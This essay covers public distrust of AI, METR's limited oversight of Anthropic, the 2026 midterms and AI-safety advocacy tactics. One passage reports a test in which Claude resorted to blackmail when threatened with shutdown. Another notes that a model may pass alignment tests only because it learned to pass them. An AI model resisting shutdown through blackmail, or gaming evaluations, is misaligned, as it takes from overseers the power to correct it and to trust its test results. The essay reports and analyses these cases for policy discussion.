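In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of AI automating research was very low, but found the evidence inadequate to establish this. In November, after a review with far more access to private data, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). But this time it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold by July.

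More access didn't mean the public could see more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents its main findings on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR was free to disclose the removal and state its overall conclusions about risk, but readers can't check how the missing evidence supports those conclusions, so they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

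In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). A bank can't dismiss a government supervisor, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it accepts free use of the companies' models, though not cash.

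METR's published verdicts embarrass Anthropic, which counts somewhat against the charge that METR is too close to the company. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger, because a reviewer the company can dismiss has to consider how each criticism will affect next year's access, even if nobody mentions it.

A legal mandate would fix that, but auditors would still need something to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment test only because it learned in training to pass such tests. The auditors who start work in Illinois in 2028 could have the authority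 METR lacks and still face these problems.

### Trading distrust for audits

Blanket distrust of AI is a poor safeguard because it keeps driverless taxis with a good safety record out of some cities but doesn't restrain a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory. An auditor with access to every decision a credit-scoring program has made can find a bias that no single applicant could see. People would do better to rely on each system as much as its record justifies, which might mean accepting an AI reading of a mammogram and checking every court case a chatbot cites.

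That is a convincing case for replacing distrust with calibrated reliance and strong audits, provided the audits exist. Calibrated reliance requires someone to measure a system's accuracy and publish the result. The studies of Waymo's crash rate show that this is feasible for everyday products. If Cotra is right about the state of the science, it isn't yet feasible for the risk of losing control of AI, so an audit of that risk would be a poor replacement for distrust.

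Distrust may also fade before formal checks are in place. The first mandatory audits of frontier developers are more than a year away and don't cover everyday uses, yet one of the meta-analyses found aversion already close to zero in the most recent experiments. In medicine, where people's objections are more personal, aversion may last much longer and leave more time to build good tests. In customer service, the informal check that distrust provides could largely disappear before anyone has proposed a formal one.

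Formal checks can also weaken after they are adopted, and voluntary ones are the easiest to drop. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a critic's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Laws last longer, but Congress can override state laws, and a draft bill that Anthropic circulated there would have overridden many of them. For that reason, Mowshowitz thought the bill might be no better than passing nothing. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic has since said it will rewrite the wording. Anthropic said this after safety advocates objected, and a company under less scrutiny might not have agreed to a change.

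It is harder to say whether good laws need a distrustful public. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass SB 53 when AI regulation was very unpopular, which suggests that a determined minority can sometimes be enough. But a law that depends on the support of a company it regulates is vulnerable if the company withdraws that support. Amodei also seems to see some value in public hostility. In his reply to the critic, he wrote that "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society".

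Aviation is the more encouraging precedent, because regulators have kept strict rules for decades even though most passengers trust airliners. Crashes are rare but impossible to hide, and they have helped by reminding everyone why the rules exist. An AI system that a company uses only internally might give the public no such reminder until the damage was already large.

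## What AI safety advocates should do about public distrust

Distrust of AI may fade before good laws are in place, so people who want those laws have to decide how to respond to it while it lasts. AI safety advocates, who work to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI, disagree about this. Some want to use public distrust to slow AI companies down, while others want to avoid using it at all. A third view, more common among people who build AI, is that distrust is harmful and the industry should win the public's trust. Advocates could also encourage distrustful people to put less effort into refusing AI products and more into demanding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models.

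### Distrust as friction

Advocates who want to use distrust describe three ways it could slow dangerous work. It could encourage insiders to speak up, because a researcher considering resigning in protest is more likely to do it if the public will approve. It could push companies into making promises, and although many of these will be insincere at first, activists and investors can hold a company to what it has said. ExxonMobil, for example, published a report on climate risk in 2018 after sustained shareholder pressure. Distrust could also lead officials to put obstacles in companies' way. A city council can ban one use of AI and a state attorney general can investigate another, and a company that expects such trouble may take more care even if no new law passes.

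A more ambitious strategy relies on moral stigma. If people came to see AI research the way many see arms dealing, talented researchers could move to other software jobs, ethical investors would sell their shares, and suppliers would drop AI companies to protect their reputations. Supporters think this could slow AI more than a law could, since stigma works without inspectors. They also argue that governments find it easier to ban something most people already think is wrong.

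Stigma has an advantage over a consumer boycott because it affects the people who do the research, so it could slow work that customers never see. But the researchers most sensitive to moral criticism may also be the ones most likely to object to a reckless experiment. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 40 of whom worry a lot about safety, and stigma drives out half of those 40 and a tenth of the rest. The company loses 26 researchers, and the worried share falls from 40% to 27%. Companies will also depend less on researchers as AI does more of their work, and stigma in America would do little to slow a laboratory in China, where far more people welcome AI.

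### The September calls for a slowdown

Events in September 2026 partly fit the idea that public distrust encourages insiders to speak out and leads companies to make promises. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". A few days later, on September 12, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

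It is hard to tell how much public distrust contributed. About half of Americans had been more concerned than excited about AI since 2023, yet the companies had kept racing. More had changed inside the industry than in public opinion. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that OpenAI's chief scientist had said the week before that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed. In July, 1,134 AI laboratory employees had signed a letter asking the government to develop the means to pace AI. Public worry may have made it easier for these people to speak, but they also had technical reasons to do so.

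Some of the promises were substantive. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators internal access, Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Anthropic later delayed a training run.

Worried voters had less effect on the White House, where they had not yet changed President Trump's basic position. When reporters asked him about the calls on September 13, he answered that "whoever wins with AI wins" and complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". His tone later softened, and Reuters reported in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. But Bloomberg reported that on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

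### Votes and money in the midterms

The congressional and local elections of November 2026 tested whether distrust changes votes. It clearly did where voters could decide on data centres directly. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build.

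The effect on candidates is less clear. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all long held by Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) also credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races as Democrats won Congress. But Republicans did badly overall, and voters had other complaints, including the cost of living and corruption.

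Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster. Its widely noticed finding that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If 85% of all House Republicans were boosters, a random 15 of them would include about 13 boosters on average.

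Two poll results from around the election seem to conflict but can both be right, because a voter may count several issues as major and still decide on the basis of something else. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan told a webinar covered by Mills that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters in exit polls called data centres a major factor. Most Republicans in the exit polls opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

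The race most directly about AI safety was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future, a political network that wants light regulation, spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. We therefore can't tell from the result whether voters reward a candidate for caring about it.

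Distrust made the industry's money less effective, or at least riskier to accept. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive race in November. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that in races where money could make a difference, most of what cryptocurrency and AI groups spent went to losing candidates, though much of that was cryptocurrency money. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI groups were already changing tactics before the vote in response to a backlash from both parties.

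So public anger can change local law and weaken a lobby. But the laws voters changed in November concerned land and buildings, and a company can train a dangerous model in any existing data centre.

### From jobs to catastrophe

Advocates of a broad movement hope that people who join because they worry about jobs or children will also support measures against catastrophic risk. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for such a movement. A protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, thinks that concerns about jobs, surveillance and children could draw far larger crowds. McCoy argues that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the groups that turn up organised will shape the legislation.

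*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages could mobilise people. Each of the 1,063 American participants completed 15 rounds, picking the most and least compelling of four messages drawn from a set of 18. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, while messages about existential risk, such as human extinction, did worst. The researchers suggest that the existential risk messages did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

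This method ranks messages against each other, so even the top-ranked message might move very few people to act. That may be true of messages about jobs in particular, because people in the focus groups cared deeply about losing work but rarely connected it to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The Social Change Lab, a British research group, likewise found that messages about extinction did worst in a trial with 3,467 adults, but messages about environmental harm did best, well ahead of those about jobs.

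Neither study measured whether people who mobilise over jobs go on to support other measures, such as inspections of AI laboratories. The closest evidence comes from experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about it without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Advocates can therefore probably talk about catastrophe without distracting people from jobs, but the experiments didn't test whether worrying about jobs leads people to worry about catastrophe.

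It helps to ask what would satisfy a potential ally. An illustrator might stop campaigning if AI companies paid for the pictures they train on, and a union might settle for rules on layoffs. Both demands are reasonable, but meeting them wouldn't make a model less dangerous. A parent's demand that outside experts test chatbots before children use them is much closer to what safety advocates want. A government that sets up independent testing and incident reporting for one purpose can extend them to another.

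### Reasons to keep a distance

The policy commentator Anton Leicht rejects the idea of a popular movement. Transformer reports his worry that AI safety would become an "omnicause", a campaign about everyone's complaints that eventually drops existential risk. Popular demands, such as a moratorium on data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. Leicht thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's general support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both.

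Tying AI safety to the dispute over data centres could also make safety a partisan issue. Newsweek scores members of Congress on AI issues from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), and data centres are the only issue in its scorecard that clearly divides the parties. Republicans average 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, while the parties' averages are close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy. Voters seem less divided than their representatives. The law professor Nathaniel Persily, also quoted by Mills, sees little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted to restrict data centres. But voters often take cues from their party, so this agreement may not last.

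Many online critics of AI dismiss talk of superintelligence as marketing and expect the technology to disappoint. They can work with safety advocates to oppose a particular product, but they have little reason to support paying inspectors to examine future AI systems.

Crude attacks on AI may also lead people to support faster AI development. By some accounts, most members of Reddit's main forum for people who want to speed AI up joined because they were annoyed by ill-informed criticism of AI, mainly of AI art. The evidence is anecdotal, and the forum had only about 13,000 members when a general forum on the same themes had 3.7 million. The effect on public opinion is probably small. It would matter more if the people put off were engineers safety advocates hoped to recruit.

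A more serious worry is that warning people how powerful AI could become makes some of them want to build it. According to Transformer, Nick Bostrom's 2014 warning about AI, *Superintelligence*, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. A government convinced of AI's importance might likewise start a military programme instead of slowing down, and Trump already describes AI as a contest to win. But this worry applies at least as much to private lobbying, because the officials being lobbied are the people who could start such a programme.

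Keeping a distance also has a downside, because other people will define the issue if safety advocates don't. The post *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* argues that a populist movement is coming regardless and that a broad coalition requires "ideological discomfort". That is a fair point about working with people one disagrees with, but it doesn't help advocates decide which of those people's demands to support.

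### Winning trust back

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, wants the industry to address public distrust. In his letter *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It*, he warns that distrust slows adoption, blocks useful projects such as data centres, and could lead to laws that hamper AI. He cites an Edelman finding that among Americans who rarely use AI, 70% give trust as a reason and 55% cite motivation and access. Those percentages total more than 100, so people could give several reasons, and distrust may not have been the deciding one.

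Ng blames much of the distrust on hype about AI's dangers, especially from companies that want their products to seem extraordinarily powerful. His example is news coverage of an Anthropic test in which Claude resorted to blackmail when threatened with shutdown. He says many viewers didn't realise how hard skilled researchers had worked to produce that behaviour. He has a good point about the coverage, but hype about catastrophe is unlikely to be the main cause of distrust. Existential risk was the least compelling of the six themes that Trippenbach and colleagues tested, so people would probably still worry about their jobs and their children if companies stopped talking about it.

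He also suspects that some people stoke fear to get laws that hold back competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made a similar accusation when he called Amodei's November proposals for legislation "regulatory capture", according to Axios. But a company can gain from a rule that is also necessary, so its motives don't show whether the danger is real.

The most useful part of Ng's letter is his demand that the industry be "genuinely worthy of trust". He wants AI's benefits to reach more people, and admits that many people hear "higher productivity" as a promise that their boss will make more money. Safety advocates can agree with him about products that have earned trust, such as AI that helps radiologists read mammograms. They disagree with him about frontier models, for which nobody yet has a good enough test to show that trust is justified.

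### Turning distrust towards developers

Advocates can redirect distrust by telling people that they can ride in a driverless taxi and still demand strict rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI. This avoids most of the harm from refusing good products and directs public pressure at work inside laboratories, which customers' choices barely affect.

Some evidence suggests that voters would listen. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in the webinar that voters felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". People who feel this way may care more about who governs AI than about whether a particular chatbot is any good. Respondents to Buchanan's poll also put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on.

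At the same event, Nick Penniman of Issue One, a political reform group, called for product-liability rules and a federal agency able to evaluate AI systems before deployment. Both proposals would go much further than current American law. Persily thought existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but not with existential risk.

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 is a partial precedent for moving from a familiar harm to broad regulation. Molly Russell took her own life in 2017, aged 14, and a coroner later found that harmful online content had contributed to her death. Her father's campaign helped build support for the Act, which covers far more than the content she saw. But the Act expanded only to other harms on online platforms. A law inspired by children's use of chatbots would naturally cover the chatbots a company sells, but not its internal systems unless somebody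 deliberately added them. California dealt with the two problems separately in 2025, passing one law on companion chatbots and another, SB 53, on frontier developers.

Public pressure can get lawmakers to act, but experts still have to make sure the law covers the right things. It also helps for advocates to keep some distance from public campaigns. An advocate can work with parents on independent testing but decline to join a campaign against a data centre whose main problem is noise.

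### Attacks on people in the industry

Moral stigma can put people in danger. At around 3:30 a.m. on April 10, 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Transformer reports that police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had written online about existential risk from AI, and officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within 48 hours police also arrested two people over shots fired at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. Those two had no reported connection to the 20-year-old.

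The man had reportedly posted 34 messages in an online chat run by PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others in AI safety also quickly condemned the attack, while many people outside the field celebrated it on social media.

The movement has also had to deal with violent language from its own side. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, parted ways with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, just over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of a podcast on which, according to Transformer, he said it would be right to respond to the AI race by burning down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people who learned of the risk would reasonably want to shut the work down.

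Transformer argues that a well-organised movement makes violence less likely because it gives angry people something else to do. It points out that decades of climate activism haven't led to many attacks on oil executives. That is plausible, but audience size also matters. If one listener in ten million turned violent, a message that reached 200 million people would produce 20 attackers, even if everyone who spread it was peaceful. A movement would have to lower that rate a great deal to make up for reaching more people.

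People who favour stigma generally reject violence and hope for enough stigma to slow AI without endangering anyone, but they can't control how the angriest listener takes the message. Advocates can lower the risk of violence by criticising decisions and laws instead of portraying researchers as monsters, and by condemning threats at once, even those against people whose work they want to stop.

### Encouraging a useful mistake

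Suppose an advocate believes that driverless taxis are safer than human drivers, but also that fear of them feeds a general hostility to AI, which might help pass a law on frontier models. Would it be dishonest for her to encourage that fear?

One argument against warning the public about AI products that advocates believe are safe is that it would damage their credibility. Suppose one AI product in ten is dangerous, and an honest group warns about 90% of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, 10% of the safe ones. Half of its warnings are then correct. If the group also starts warning about products it believes are safe, so that it warns about half of all safe ones, only one warning in six is correct. People who notice will pay less attention to all its warnings, including those about frontier models.

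Safety advocates depend on being trusted much more than the industry does, because they are asking people to believe in a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The industry's lobbyists may be less scrupulous, but the industry can rely on money and popular products. Even if most voters never check advocates' claims, their opponents have every reason to check them and publicise the false ones.

Another argument against exploiting false fears of AI is that it disrespects the people who hold them. Someone who avoids breast screening because of a false scare about AI takes on a medical risk for a political plan that nobody told her about. Kant argued that a policy affecting other people's rights is wrong if it would fail once made public. An advocate who found people's mistaken fear of driverless taxis useful could hardly announce that she wanted it to continue without undermining her plan.

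Campaigners often appeal to emotion, and an advertisement that frightens smokers with pictures of diseased lungs doesn't obviously disrespect them, because smoking does cause lung disease. An emotional appeal helps people take a fact seriously when the emotion fits the fact, but otherwise it misleads them.

The best argument for encouraging the mistake is that even a very small reduction in the risk of human extinction would outweigh many road injuries. If a campaign against driverless taxis cut that risk by one in a million, it would save about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people on average. But the campaign could just as easily raise the risk by a similar amount, for instance by discrediting safety advocates shortly before an important vote. Nobody can estimate either effect that precisely. The extra road injuries are much easier to predict, because Waymo's crash record is public.

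It is harder to judge whether advocates may stay silent about a claim they doubt than whether they may encourage it. In Buchanan's focus groups, some people wondered whether data centres would expand surveillance. An advocate who shares a platform with them may doubt this and still oppose the same project for other reasons. She doesn't have to correct every ally in public, any more than other campaigners do. But she shouldn't put the claim in her leaflets, and if someone asks her whether it is true, she should say what she believes.
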